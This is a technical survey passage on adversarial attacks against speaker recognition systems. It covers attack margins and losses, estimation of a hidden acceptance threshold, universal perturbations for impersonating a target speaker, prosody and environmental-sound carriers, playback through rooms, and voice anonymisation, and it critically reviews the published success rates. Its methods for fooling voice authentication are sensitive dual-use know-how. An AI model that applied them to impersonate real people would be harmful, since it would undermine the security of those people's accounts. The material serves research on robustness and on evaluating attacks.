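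m(x) = max(θ, maxᵢ≠ₜ Sᵢ(x)) − Sₜ(x)

The margin is positive while the attack still falls short, zero at the decision boundary and negative beyond it.

Suppose θ is 0.55, and a recording scores 0.30 against Ana, 0.62 against Ben and 0.41 against Chloe. The system outputs "Ben", but the attacker wants "Chloe". The larger of 0.55 and 0.62 is 0.62, so the margin is 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21.

Now suppose that a perturbation lowers Ben's score to 0.50 and doesn't change the other two scores. The threshold is now higher than Ben's score, so Chloe's score has to reach the threshold instead, and the margin is 0.55 − 0.41 = 0.14. A closed-set system has no threshold, so its margin is 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09. If the attacker then raises Chloe's score by 0.10, to 0.51, the closed-set system outputs "Chloe", but the open-set system rejects the recording because her score is still 0.04 below the threshold.

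Lowering a rival's score helps the attacker only up to a point. In the example, lowering Ben's score from 0.62 to 0.55 reduces the open-set margin by 0.07, but lowering it further has no effect. The attacker then has to raise Chloe's score.

Leaving θ out of the formula gives the closed-set margin, and leaving out the rivals gives θ − S(x), the margin for getting a stranger accepted in verification. The open-set margin is never smaller than the closed-set margin, so every perturbation that succeeds against an open-set system also succeeds against a closed-set system with the same scores. The smallest distance d* at which an attack works is therefore at least as large in the open-set task.

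An experiment by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *AS2T*, suggests how much the threshold matters. They enrolled ten speakers in an ECAPA-TDNN system and attacked it with recordings by ten strangers, changing no sample by more than 0.002. One of their losses, −Sₜ(x), does not depend on θ or the rivals' scores, so a single gradient step should produce the same perturbed recordings for both tasks. The closed-set system identified 76.0% of them as the chosen speaker, while the open-set system identified only 34.3%. So in roughly four attempts out of ten, the chosen speaker had the highest score but stayed below the threshold.

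### The confidence constant and the hidden threshold

FakeBob does not minimise the margin without limit. Its loss is

J(x) = max(m(x), −κ)

where κ is a confidence constant of zero or more. If κ is 0, the loss stops falling as soon as the margin reaches zero, and the attacker ends up with a recording that only just gets the target label. A positive κ keeps the loss falling until the target's score exceeds both θ and every rival by κ. With κ = 0.10 and Ben at 0.50, Chloe's score has to reach 0.65 instead of 0.55.

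κ has the units of the score, so its value depends on the system. For closed-set attacks meant to carry over to other systems, Chen and colleagues set κ to 10 on their i-vector system and to 0.2 on an older system based on Gaussian mixture models (GMM). In one test they made recordings against an i-vector system and submitted them to a second one that differed in a single important parameter. The success rate rose with κ and reached 100% at κ = 4.5. That test used ε = 0.05, 25 times the bound in their main experiment.

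The margin contains θ, which a black-box attacker does not know. FakeBob estimates it from a rejected recording:

1. The attacker takes the recording's highest score as a first estimate, which must be below θ because the system rejected the recording.
2. The attacker raises the estimate by a fixed step, one tenth of its initial size.
3. The attacker perturbs the recording until its highest score reaches the estimate or the system accepts it.
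4. If the system has accepted it, the score at that moment is the final estimate. Otherwise the attacker goes back to the second step.

The estimate cannot be lower than the true threshold θ, so a score that reaches the estimate also passes θ. On the i-vector system, the procedure took about ten minutes to produce an estimate of 1.47 for a true threshold of 1.45. In verification, θ is a constant in the margin, so it affects when the attack stops but not the direction of any step. In open-set identification, θ also determines when lowering a rival's score stops helping.

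### When the source or the target has not enrolled

FakeBob's open-set attack alters an unenrolled speaker's recording so that the system labels it as an enrolled speaker. AS2T, short for "arbitrary source-to-target", extends the attack to every sensible combination of source and target. The source speaker may be enrolled or not, and the target may be a particular enrolled speaker, a rejection or any wrong label. Chen and colleagues exclude attacks aimed at getting an unenrolled speaker rejected, because rejection is already the correct result. For closed-set systems, they also exclude all attacks aimed at rejection, and untargeted attacks that start from an unenrolled speaker, whom such a system misidentifies anyway.

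Ten cases remain. In the table, s is the source speaker and t is the target. The success rates are after two gradient steps of 0.0004 each, with a randomly chosen target where the attack needs one.

| Task | Source | Wanted label | Most successful loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set | enrolled | another speaker t | −Sₜ | 67.9% |
| Open-set | stranger | speaker t | −Sₜ | 93.4% |
| Open-set | enrolled | reject | highest score − θ, or Sₛ | 98.2% |
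| Open-set | enrolled | any other speaker | max(θ, Sₛ) − best other score | 84.6% |
| Open-set | stranger | any speaker | θ − highest score | 100% |
| Closed-set | enrolled | another speaker t | best rival − Sₜ | 81.9% |
| Closed-set | stranger | speaker t | cross-entropy | 99.3% |
| Closed-set | enrolled | any other speaker | Sₛ − best other score | 90.8% |
| Verification | enrolled | reject | S − θ | 95.2% |
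| Verification | stranger | accept | θ − S | 99.1% |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, which a standard formula computes from the scores. After five steps, the most successful loss had a success rate of at least 99.9% in every case. The choice of loss therefore mainly determines how fast an attack works when the attacker knows the system completely.

FakeBob's open-set margin is slower than −Sₜ at the task it was designed for. With an enrolled source and a chosen target, it succeeded in 62.1% of attempts after two steps, compared with 67.9% for −Sₜ and 49.6% for the closed-set margin. The closed-set margin probably does worst because it still rewards lowering a rival's score after that score has dropped below θ and can no longer affect the decision. With a stranger as the source, all the scores usually start below θ, so the open-set margin equals θ − Sₜ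 and gives the same steps as −Sₜ. The measured rates fit this explanation, with 92.9% for the open-set margin, 93.4% for −Sₜ and 43.8% for the closed-set margin.

However, no value of −Sₜ guarantees that the attack has succeeded. The Carlini–Wagner attack requires such a value because it switches to shrinking the perturbation once the loss is low enough. Chen and colleagues therefore use this attack only with losses, such as FakeBob's margin, that guarantee the wanted result when they are zero or less.

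In verification, it does not matter whether the loss is cross-entropy or the difference between S and θ. The two increase and decrease together, so their gradients have the same signs, and these attacks use only the signs.

Strangers are easier to disguise than enrolled speakers. An enrolled speaker starts with a very high score against their own stored vector, which the attacker has to overcome, whereas a stranger's scores are all similarly low. Getting a voice rejected is easier still, since the scores only have to fall below θ and no particular speaker has to score highest.

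The cases also correspond to different motives. In a smart home, any family member might be allowed to switch on the lights, but only the parents to change the heating. A burglar who wants to switch on the lights needs the system to identify him as any enrolled speaker, while changing the heating requires it to identify him as a parent. Someone who perturbs a family member's commands so that the system rejects them causes a denial of service.

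### Is y the true speaker or the system's output?

In the formal definition, y is the system's output for x, whereas Carlini and Wagner use the correct label for x. The choice matters only when the system's output is wrong.

Suppose Ana is speaking and the system already outputs "Ben". If y is the true speaker, Ben is a permitted target, and the attacker succeeds with δ = 0. If y is the system's output, Ana is a permitted target and Ben is not, so a perturbation that corrects the system's mistake counts as an attack. An experimenter can avoid both of these unreasonable results by using only recordings that the system labels correctly before the attack.

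The correct label for a stranger in open-set identification and verification is "reject", so Chen and colleagues define their open-set attack for recordings that the system rejects. A closed-set system has no correct label for a stranger, so y can only be the system's output. If every answer counts as an error instead, the untargeted success rate is uninformative, because it is 100% even without a perturbation. In the results that Chen and colleagues report for AS2T, this rate for strangers against the closed-set system is 100% for every loss and every number of steps.

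A milder form of the same problem occurs whenever a success rate includes errors the system would have made anyway. AS2T's untargeted success rate for closed-set systems is 100% minus the accuracy. For ECAPA-TDNN, which was 99.9% accurate on unperturbed recordings, this adds only 0.1 points. Another of the paper's 14 systems was only 58.8% accurate, so by this measure an attacker who did nothing would succeed 41.2% of the time.

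If a share b of the recordings already has the wanted label and the reported success rate is r, then the rate among the recordings that needed an attack is

(r − b) / (1 − b)

provided that the perturbation does not undo any of the existing errors. With b = 10%, a reported 99% becomes 98.9%, and a reported 30% becomes 22%. The correction hardly affects FakeBob's main result, but it can matter for attacks that carry over poorly from one system to another. When Chen and colleagues made open-set recordings against their i-vector system and submitted them to the GMM system, 5% succeeded. The GMM system accepts 11.2% of strangers' recordings with no perturbation at all, so the 5% is hardly evidence that the perturbations carried over.

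"Untargeted" has more than one meaning too. For closed-set systems, FakeBob's untargeted rate counts every recording that the system does not assign to the source speaker. For open-set systems, it counts every recording that the system does not reject. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an attack that needs no queries, likewise counts a recording as a success if the system accepts it as any enrolled speaker. But if the source speaker is enrolled, a rejection is also a wrong label. In AS2T, a single step that lowered only the source speaker's score led the open-set system to reject 83.9% of the recordings, yet the untargeted rate for that loss is 0%. The untargeted column evidently counts only recordings that the system assigned to a different enrolled speaker. Counting rejections as well would raise the rate from 0% to at least 83.9%.

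The success rate of a targeted attack also depends on how the target is chosen. Chen and colleagues tested a single step with −Sₜ on an open-set system, starting from an enrolled speaker's voice. The success rate was 9.4% when the target was a random enrolled speaker and 0.3% when it was the enrolled speaker with the lowest score.

Definitions also differ in what a listener must hear. QFA2SR's definition is weaker than FakeBob's because it requires only that people do not think the voice belongs to the speaker the system names. A recording so distorted that it sounds like nobody in particular would meet this definition.

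### Impersonation and evasion

In verification research, "target" has a different meaning. A trial is a pair of recordings, one from enrolment and one new, that the system judges. In a **target trial** both come from the same person, and in a **non-target trial** they come from different people. Yao, Luo and Zhang (2023) use these terms to define two attacks in *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition*. Impersonation raises the score of a non-target trial above the threshold θ, and evasion lowers the score of a target trial below it.

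| | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker of x | someone else | the enrolled speaker |
| Kind of trial | non-target | target |
| Output for x | reject | accept |
| Label y_t | accept | reject |
| Quantity to maximise | S | −S |

"Target" can describe either a speaker or a trial. If Ana tries to pass for Ben, Ben is the attacker's target speaker, but the pair of recordings is a non-target trial because the voices belong to different people. If Ben perturbs his own voice so that the system fails to recognise him, the pair is a target trial because both recordings are of Ben, but the attack has no target speaker. A reader who confuses the two uses will mistake results on impersonation for results on evasion, or the reverse.

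In verification, targeted and untargeted attacks on a given recording coincide because the recording has only one wrong label. Yao and colleagues can still call impersonation "targeted" and evasion "untargeted", because impersonation and evasion start from different recordings. FakeBob's verification attack is always an impersonation, and its 40 scenarios do not include evasion.

A success rate should be labelled as measuring either impersonation or evasion. In the AS2T experiment, a single step achieved impersonation in 56.9% of attempts and evasion in 68.7%. After two smaller steps, the rates were 99.1% for impersonation and 95.2% for evasion, so these figures do not show that either attack is easier in general.

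### Definitions without a speaker label

Some authors drop the speaker label and measure only how far the speaker vector moves. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, attack DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system, and define y_t as a phrase that the system should transcribe. Their second condition concerns the speaker: d(f(x), f(x′)) ≫ 0, where x′ is the changed recording, f(x) is now the speaker vector and d measures the distance between two vectors. They call the movement of the speaker vector identity drift.

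The sign ≫ means "much greater than", but the definition gives no number for it, so nobody can check whether a particular recording qualifies. The attack minimises only the size of the perturbation and the transcription error, and Dar and colleagues measure the drift afterwards. To do so, they bring back a threshold, set so that only 0.1% of pairs from different speakers pass. With ECAPA-TDNN, 100% of perturbed recordings still matched their speaker when the phrase was "yes" or "open the door". For a 19-word sentence, 44% matched with ECAPA-TDNN and 72% with a second network. Dar and colleagues attribute the decline to the length and speech sounds of the phrase. The two phrases with the worst drift also had some of the loudest perturbations, at an SNR of about 15 dB, so loudness may account for part of the drift.

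For people who want to protect their privacy, moving the vector can be the whole aim. Such a speaker perturbs their own recordings before publishing them, so that software cannot recognise the voice while friends still can. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, minimise the cosine similarity between the speaker vectors before and after the change:

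J = cos(v, v′)

The loss contains no target speaker, no rival and no threshold. For male speakers, the attack raised the EER of the attacked ECAPA-TDNN network from 1.21% to 56.74%. At 50% the scores are no better than guessing, and above that strangers tend to score higher than the real speaker. On a network that the attack had not used, the EER rose only to 18.01%. The protection is also easy to weaken, since adding faint random noise lowered the EER from 56.74% to 13.03%.

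These tests used the original voice for enrolment and the perturbed one for the attempt, so the results show how well the perturbation hides the link to the original. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization*, call this de-identification. They also want unlinkability, meaning that software cannot tell that two perturbed recordings come from the same person. Moving away from the original does not ensure this. If two of Ana's recordings both have the vector (1, 0) and the perturbation moves both to (0, 1), each has a similarity of 0 to the original and of 1 to the other. Software then cannot link them to Ana's earlier recordings, but it can still tell that they come from the same person.

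A target label solves this and creates another difficulty. If everybody's recordings move towards the same designated speaker, software can no longer sort them by person, but that speaker is a real human being whose voice identity now appears on other people's speech. Chen and colleagues replace the real person with an average. While training the network that generates the perturbations, they take a batch of K recordings by various speakers, compute the mean μ of the perturbed speaker vectors, and minimise

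J = −(1/K) · (cos(v′₁, μ) + … + cos(v′_K, μ))

This pulls the whole batch towards one artificial speaker, who is different for each batch. The full loss also includes the cosine similarity to the original and a term for sound quality. The method amounts to a targeted attack whose target is not a real person and is not enrolled in any system.

Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, also do not use the speaker vector. They consider software that anonymises speech by converting it to an artificial voice. An attacker trying to identify a speaker can collect that person's ordinary recordings from social media, run them through the same software and compare the results with the anonymised speech. The speaker can guard against this by perturbing the ordinary recordings before uploading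 them. The software represents each short stretch of speech by one entry from a fixed list of codes, and the perturbation aims to change as many of these codes as possible. The search for a perturbation stops when 95% of the codes have changed or after 700 steps.

Against the stronger of two attackers, this raised the EER from 14.33% to 30.59% with a bound of 0.1 and to 44.51% with a bound of 0.3. A speech recogniser's word error rate on the uploaded speech also rose, from 1.85% to 2.39% and 7.01% at the same bounds. For a second anonymiser, the bound of 0.3 gave an EER of 47.36% and a word error rate of only 2.19%. Panariello and colleagues never optimised the perturbation against a speaker recognition system. It garbles the anonymiser's output so badly that little of the voice remains to compare.

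## Which changes may the attacker make?

The bound ε limits how far a changed recording may be from the original, and the search space Ω limits which kinds of change the attacker may make. These are separate choices, so under the same ε, one attacker may alter every sample freely, while another may only mix in birdsong at different volumes.

In the three-sample example, a perturbation reduced the gap of 0.7 by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, and the smallest successful L∞ norm was 0.10. There, Ω contained every list of three numbers. If the attacker can only shift all three samples by the same amount a, the reduction is 3a − 4a = −a, so a has to be −0.7. If only the third sample may change, no perturbation works at any size. Removing perturbations from Ω can never make the minimum distance d* smaller, because those that remain were already available. Attackers still choose smaller sets because they can be quicker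 to search, or because the perturbations in them can sound more natural or better survive being played through a loudspeaker.

Duan and colleagues sort perturbations by their "carrier", the kind of sound they consist of. The carriers are noise, altered features of the speech itself (such as its pitch), and environmental sounds. An attacker who may add any waveform usually produces noise.

### Any added waveform

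In the plain case, the only requirement is that the result be valid audio:

x′ = x + δ, with −1 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every sample i

If samples must stay between −1 and 1 and the attack also has an L∞ bound of 0.002, a sample at 0.999 may fall to 0.997 but rise only to 1. Loud recordings therefore leave the attacker slightly less room than quiet ones. For the Carlini–Wagner attack in AS2T, Chen and colleagues avoid clipping by writing x′ = tanh(z). Since tanh maps any real number to one between −1 and 1, the optimiser can choose z freely.

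Saving the recording in a 16-bit file narrows Ω further. Rounding to whole steps weakened the perturbation in the 16,000-sample example, and it can erase one completely. If the original comes from a 16-bit file, rounding erases any perturbation that changes every sample by less than half a step, about 0.000015 on the fractional scale.

Rounding can remove a perturbation that works before saving. If the recording in that example is three times as long, a change of 0.48 steps per sample is enough to close the gap, but rounding removes the whole perturbation and restores the original file. The attacker can still succeed by raising 22,938 of the samples by one full step and leaving the rest unchanged.

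Rounding matters little at the bounds used in published attacks. FakeBob's bound of 0.002 is about 66 steps on the 16-bit scale, so a rounding error of half a step is less than 1% of the largest allowed change. Duan and colleagues submitted their recordings as 16-bit files and still succeeded in 45.8% to 80.8% of attempts against open-source systems.

### Changes to the spectral features

Some attackers change the table of spectral features that the network takes in. If φ(x) is the table computed from recording x, the changed input is

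φ(x) + δ

where δ is now a table of the same shape. The difficulty is that there may be no recording with these features. Imagine a recording of two samples, a = 2 and b = 1. One window covers only a and another covers both, and the feature of each window is its energy. The features are then 4 and 4 + 1 = 5. If the attacker lowers the second to 3, b² would have to be −1, which is impossible for a real sample.

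Real feature tables have the same problem because their windows overlap. Kreuk and colleagues used 64-millisecond windows starting every 4 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows share 60 milliseconds of sound. With 65 features per window, a second of speech becomes 16,250 numbers, but a second of their recordings had only 8,000 samples. Real recordings can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible tables.

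Kreuk and colleagues therefore rebuilt audio with the Griffin–Lim algorithm, which searches for a waveform whose spectrogram is close to a given one. The attacker's final recording is x′ = R(φ(x) + δ), where R is the rebuilding step. Its features generally differ somewhat from the ones the attacker chose. The high white-box success rates in that paper come from altered features given directly to the network, so they do not show how often a rebuilt recording would fool the same network.

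Rebuilding the audio also affects the system, even without a perturbation. One network accepted 16% of impostors when tested on rebuilt audio, compared with 4.88% when tested on the original features.

When the attacker changes the features instead of the waveform, ε limits the change to the features. If these are natural logarithms of energy, for example, adding 0.2 multiplies the energy in a band by about 1.22, whether the band is loud or nearly silent. The same ε therefore allows a much larger change to the waveform where the speech is loud. A guarantee proved for bounded changes to the features also does not directly give a bound on changes to the waveform.

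An attacker with white-box access can avoid rebuilding altogether by calculating gradients back to the samples, as Carlini and Wagner did.

### One perturbation for every utterance

Normally the attacker makes a new perturbation for each recording. That is impractical if a bank asks the caller to read random digits, because the attacker does not know the recording x in advance. A universal perturbation has to work whatever the attacker says.

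Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, make a perturbation of fixed length and repeat it until it is as long as the recording. If δ has m samples, the changed recording is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δⱼ, with j = ((i − 1) mod m) + 1

so sample m + 1 again receives δ₁. A one-second perturbation then has 16,000 numbers to optimise, however long the speech.

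The order of the quantifiers changes too:

- ordinary attack: for every x there is a δ such that f(x + δ) = y_t
- universal attack: there is a δ such that for every x, f(x + δ′) = y_t

where δ′ is the repeated perturbation. The universal condition is much stronger. Consider two recordings, one of which gets the target label only if its first sample rises by at least 0.1, and the other only if its first sample falls by at least 0.1. Each can be attacked with an L∞ norm of 0.1, but no single perturbation works for both. The smallest universal perturbation can never be smaller than the one needed for the most difficult recording.

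Nobody can test every possible utterance. Zhang and colleagues optimise δ on 15 recordings of the same attacker and test it on that person's other recordings. They minimise the sum

J(δ) = Σₙ max(θ − S(xₙ + δ′), −κ)

where S is the score against the target speaker and κ the confidence constant. With κ = 0, the sum reaches zero only when all 15 recordings pass, because a recording that passes easily cannot compensate for one that fails.

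On new recordings, the perturbation worked in 98.65% of cases when attacker and target had the same gender and in 96.40% when they did not. It is universal only across the words spoken, so a different attacker or target requires a new perturbation. Its bound, ε = 0.03, was 15 times FakeBob's. Once the perturbation met the speaker condition, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average strength of its spectrum so that a speech recogniser could still transcribe the words. For pairs of the same gender, this raised the SNR from 16.90 to 23.66 dB and lowered the word error rate from 32.33% to 19.43%, compared with 12.95% for clean speech.

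### Changes of pitch, rhythm and prosody

Adding a waveform is only one way to change speech. Playing a recording at r times its speed gives

x′(t) = x(r · t)

Speeding up a three-second recording by a factor of 1.25 shortens it to 2.4 seconds, or from 48,000 samples to 38,400, so the difference x′ − x and its norm are undefined. Even when the lengths match, a change that listeners can't hear can have a large norm. Delaying a steady 200 Hz tone by 2.5 milliseconds, half its period, reverses the sign of every sample, but the tone sounds the same. If the tone has an amplitude of 0.5, the L∞ norm of the change is 1.

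Duan and colleagues searched pitch shifts of up to 25 semitones in either direction, in steps of one semitone, and speeds from 0.2 to 2 times the original, in steps of 0.2. If searched together, these settings would give only 510 combinations. But even this small search space includes very large changes, since raising the pitch by 25 semitones multiplies it by more than four. They therefore measured the distance with a score that predicts listeners' ratings.

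Prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, allows finer control than a single shift in pitch or speed. Yu, Chang and colleagues, in *SMACK*, use a speech generator G that takes in the words t₀ of the original recording, the original recording x₀ itself and a vector p:

x′ = G(t₀, x₀, p)

The attacker changes only p, the list of values that control how pitch, loudness and timing vary through the sentence. The generator computes a description of the speaker's general tone of voice from x₀ and keeps it fixed. Longer sentences need more control values, so the search changes both the length of p and its values.

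The formal condition is that a person hears the same speaker in x′ as in x₀, with no numerical limit ε on the size of the change. In the calculation, Yu and colleagues replace the listener with NISQA, a neural network that rates speech quality from 1 to 5. NISQA rates x′ without comparing it with x₀, so a clear recording of someone else could score just as well. Therefore, only the generator's design keeps the voice close to the original.

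QFA2SR's listening test also does not show whether the altered speech still sounded like the source speaker. The 168 participants compared each altered recording with a genuine recording of the target speaker and judged whether both came from the same person. They gave a wrong or uncertain answer in 7.82% of cases, so the altered speech rarely sounded like the target, as the paper's definition requires.

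SMACK succeeded in 99.2% of attempts against two older systems, one based on i-vectors and one on Gaussian mixture models, with 848 queries on average. When Yu and colleagues repeated FakeBob for comparison, it succeeded in 99.0% of attempts with 1,766 queries. Restricting the attacker to prosody did not lower the success rate in these tests, but they did not include a modern speaker network such as ECAPA-TDNN.

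### Weighted environmental sounds

An attacker can also take a fixed collection of sounds, such as a brook, hail or an alarm, and choose only their volumes. Duan and colleagues write the changed recording as

x′ = x + γ₁δ₁ + γ₂δ₂ + … + γ_Kδ_K, with γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_K ≤ ε

Each δₖ is now a whole sound clip, and γₖ is its weight. The final attack uses 50 clips chosen from a collection of 200, with the pitch of each adjusted in advance, and sets ε to 0.08. The attacker has to find 50 weights instead of tens of thousands of numbers.

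The bound limits the sound itself only under two further assumptions. First, the weights must not be negative, or weights of 1 and −1 would add up to 0 while both clips played at full volume. Second, the clips must share a common scale. If no sample in any clip exceeds 1 in magnitude, no sample in the weighted sum of the clips can exceed ε in magnitude, so the condition implies an L∞ bound.

Duan and colleagues describe the condition as a limit on total energy, but energy depends on the squares of the weights. A clip weighted at 0.08 has 0.0064 times its original energy. Two unrelated clips with the same original energy, each weighted at 0.04, have half as much energy in total, although their weights also add up to 0.08.

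A plausible background noise can be clearly audible without making a listener suspicious, so a "small" change need not be hard to hear. For this reason, Duan and colleagues add a perceptual score to the loss. As printed, their formula rewards a lower score, although higher scores mean better quality, so they presumably meant to use the shortfall from the best score.

They also tested how well the three kinds of carrier pass from one system to another. They made 480 recordings of each kind against substitute models and gave them to four other models. The share that received the same wrong label from both models depended on the design of the substitute:

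| Carrier | Same wrong label from both models |
|---|---|
| Noise | 11–14% |
| Altered pitch and rhythm | 15–22% |
| Environmental sounds | 23–27% |

The narrower spaces did better, even though restricting Ω cannot lower d*. This is possible because d* concerns the best perturbation for one system, while these attackers optimised against a substitute. An attacker who can change every sample freely may exploit features of the substitute that other models do not share. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the carriers had different distance measures and Duan and colleagues did not match them for loudness.

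The final attack optimised the weights against six substitute models together. It succeeded against ECAPA-TDNN in 79.2% of attempts in closed-set identification and 56.7% in both open-set identification and verification when the source and target speakers were of the same gender.

### Inputs to a speech generator

FakeBob estimates a gradient from noisy copies of a recording. This becomes inefficient when the recording has many samples, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient. In n dimensions, fifty random directions together typically capture only about √(50/n) of the gradient's length. That is about 3% for three seconds of raw audio, where n = 48,000, and about 51% in a space of 192 dimensions, the size of an ECAPA-TDNN speaker vector.

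In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang and colleagues therefore search the inputs of a speech generator:

x′ = G(z)

where z is a much shorter vector than the recording. They argue that a shorter vector is not enough, because a small step in z should also change the speaker score in a predictable way. Ordinary text-to-speech systems do not guarantee this. When Hwang and colleagues computed speaker vectors from recordings, gave them to existing generators and computed vectors from the resulting speech, the similarity to the original speaker was often close to that between different people.

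They therefore retrained YourTTS, a text-to-speech system, with two losses. One rewards the generator for producing speech whose speaker vector matches the vector it received. The other preserves the similarities between all pairs in a batch, so that voices that are close before generation remain close afterwards. The text stays the same throughout, so the voice is the main thing to learn. The training uses the attacker's own speaker network, which differs from the attacked systems.

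The table gives success rates and average numbers of queries against five verification systems. The looser threshold is set at the equal error rate (EER), and the stricter one minimises a weighted sum of errors. The averages include only successful attempts, and the attacker could make up to 50,000 queries per attempt.

| What the attacker searches | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
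| Raw audio | 100%, 6,300 queries | 100%, 13,600 queries |
| Inputs to the original YourTTS | 97.0%, 4,400 queries | 72.6%, 11,000 queries |
| Inputs to the retrained generator | 100%, 300 queries | 100%, 800 queries |

Hwang and colleagues report about 10 times fewer queries on average. Compared with raw audio alone, the table shows 17 to 21 times fewer. Raw audio always contains a solution, but in a smaller space the generator may be unable to produce any speech that scores high enough, or the search may stall before it finds some. With the original YourTTS, the success rate against one system fell to 37%.

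In a second attack, the attacker makes only 50 queries, using recordings chosen before seeing any scores. The recordings' speaker vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. If the attacked system judges similarity much as the attacker's own network does, each score is approximately one coordinate of the enrolled speaker's vector. If two recordings had the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), scores of 0.6 and 0.8 would give the estimate (0.6, 0.8). The generator then turns the estimated vector into speech.

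The reported success rate of up to 91.65% is for the most vulnerable of the five systems at the looser threshold, where the other four ranged from 62.23% to 85.47%. At the stricter threshold, all five ranged from 17.03% to 59.83%. None of the systems was a live commercial service, because providers restricted such tests and did not give Hwang and colleagues the permission they requested.

Hwang and colleagues class their method as impersonation because it has no source recording to stay close to. One could formally choose any recording x of the same length and set δ = G(z) − x, where G(z) is the generated speech, but this δ need not be small. Adding a bound such as ε = 0.002 would probably rule out every output, because a generator that speaks a fixed sentence is very unlikely to come that close to a given waveform. SMACK also uses a generator, but gives it the source recording and requires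 the source speaker to remain recognisable.

To compare query counts fairly, Hwang and colleagues also removed the limit on the perturbation from the raw-audio attack and started it from a random three-second signal. The saving in queries therefore applies to finding any audio that the system accepts. We can't infer from it how many queries a generator would save an attacker who has to keep the perturbation within a bound.

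### Playback through a room

So far, the attacked system has received exactly the file that the attacker made. If a loudspeaker plays the file, the system receives a distorted version, T(x + δ). Chen and colleagues describe three causes: the loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, walls reflect the sound, and other sounds are present in the room. Their model covers the last two explicitly:

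T(x) = r ⊗ x + n

Here n is background noise and r is the room impulse response, the sound a microphone would record after a brief click. The sign ⊗ means convolution, which replaces each sample with a copy of that response, scaled by the sample, and adds all the copies. The response (1, 0.5), for example, adds an echo one sample later at half the strength.

An echo like this can defeat the attack in the three-sample example. The perturbation (0.100, −0.100, 0) arrives as (0.100, −0.050, −0.050). Ignoring the echo's effect on the original speech, it reduces the gap by 3 · 0.100 + 4 · 0.050 = 0.5 instead of 0.7.

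The attacker rarely knows the exact distortion in advance, so the condition on the label has to cover a set of them:

P(f(T(x + δ)) = y_t) ≥ 1 − ρ and D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

P is the probability when the distortion T is drawn at random from the chosen set, and ρ is the failure rate that the attacker tolerates. A perturbation can meet this definition for the distortions found in small offices but not for those in airports, so a success rate means little without a description of them.

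In practice, Chen and colleagues minimise an average loss. At each step they draw K distortions, apply them to the current recording, average the K losses and add a penalty for distance. A low average loss does not guarantee a high success rate. If the margins in four rooms are −0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is −0.15, but the attack succeeds only in the first room. Counting every negative margin as zero raises the average to 0.075, so the optimiser continues to reduce the margins in the three rooms where the attack fails. Zhang and colleagues use a cut-off of this kind and include a room response in the loss for each utterance.

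In one physical test, the attacker speaks while a nearby laptop plays only the perturbation, so the microphone receives T(x) + T(δ′). ε limits the perturbation's sample values in the file, but the laptop's volume setting determines its level in the room, so ε no longer fixes how loud the perturbation is relative to the voice. When one loudspeaker plays x + δ as a single file, turning up the volume raises both parts equally.

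Zhang and colleagues raised ε from 0.03 to 0.05 for playback. In simulation, they trained on 773 measured room responses and tested on 242 others, and success rates were similar to those without a room. In a real meeting room, with two men taking turns as attacker and target, the attack succeeded for all 15 test sentences. Random noise with the same L∞ norm never succeeded. But Zhang and colleagues had measured that room's response beforehand, so the result does not show how well the perturbation would work in an unfamiliar room.

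Yu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often at greater distances. Without correction for the room, SMACK's success rate, which apparently includes attacks on speech-to-text systems, fell from 56.8% at 50 centimetres to 30.4% at two metres. FakeBob's fell from 33.7% to 12.8%. Adding an estimate of the room response to the calculation raised the rates at 50 centimetres to 64.7% for SMACK and 40.3% for FakeBob, but at two metres SMACK did not improve and FakeBob reached only 14.6%. The speaker recognition systems handled only 64.2% of unperturbed recordings correctly at two metres, so some of the failed attacks may reflect the systems' general difficulty with distant speech.

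## What do Lp norms and decibels say about a change in sound?

The distance D limits the size of the changes that Ω allows. Most papers use an Lp norm for D and also report a figure in decibels. Both are calculated from the sample values alone, so the same figure can result from a faint hiss, a loud click or a change that nobody can hear. Simple formulas relate the two measures, but they often give only a limit instead of an exact value.

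The example in this section is three seconds of speech at 16 kHz, so it has n = 48,000 samples. Its largest sample value is 0.5, and its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared sample, is 0.05. The L∞ bound ε is 0.002 (about 66 steps of 16-bit audio), as in FakeBob.

### Hiss and clicks

If the loss is roughly linear, the best perturbation under each norm has a typical shape. The table includes L0, the number of samples that change.

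| Limit on | What the attacker does | Typical sound |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | changes every sample by ε | steady hiss |
| L2 | changes each sample in proportion to its effect on the loss | uneven noise |
| L1 | puts the whole change into the most effective samples | clicks |
| L0 | changes a few samples as far as the file format allows | loud clicks |

Under L∞, the changes usually switch irregularly between positive and negative, which produces something like white noise, a hiss with equal energy at all frequencies. *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2021) describes its perturbations of one-word voice commands as a slight hiss, although that attack changed wavelet coefficients (the strengths of short wave-like components) instead of individual samples.

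L2 limits the perturbation's total energy. Doubling the change to one sample takes four times the energy, so L2 favors spreading the perturbation over many samples. L1 doesn't penalize concentrating it in a few. In the example, an L1 limit of 96 allows every sample to change by 0.002, but it also allows 192 samples to change by 0.5, which would add a crackle of 64 clicks a second, each as high as the peak of the speech.

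In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) point out the same weakness in images. An attack that changes only a few pixels usually has to change them a lot, which people may notice. Croce and Hein therefore also limit how much each pixel can change, and allow changes only where the image already varies a lot.

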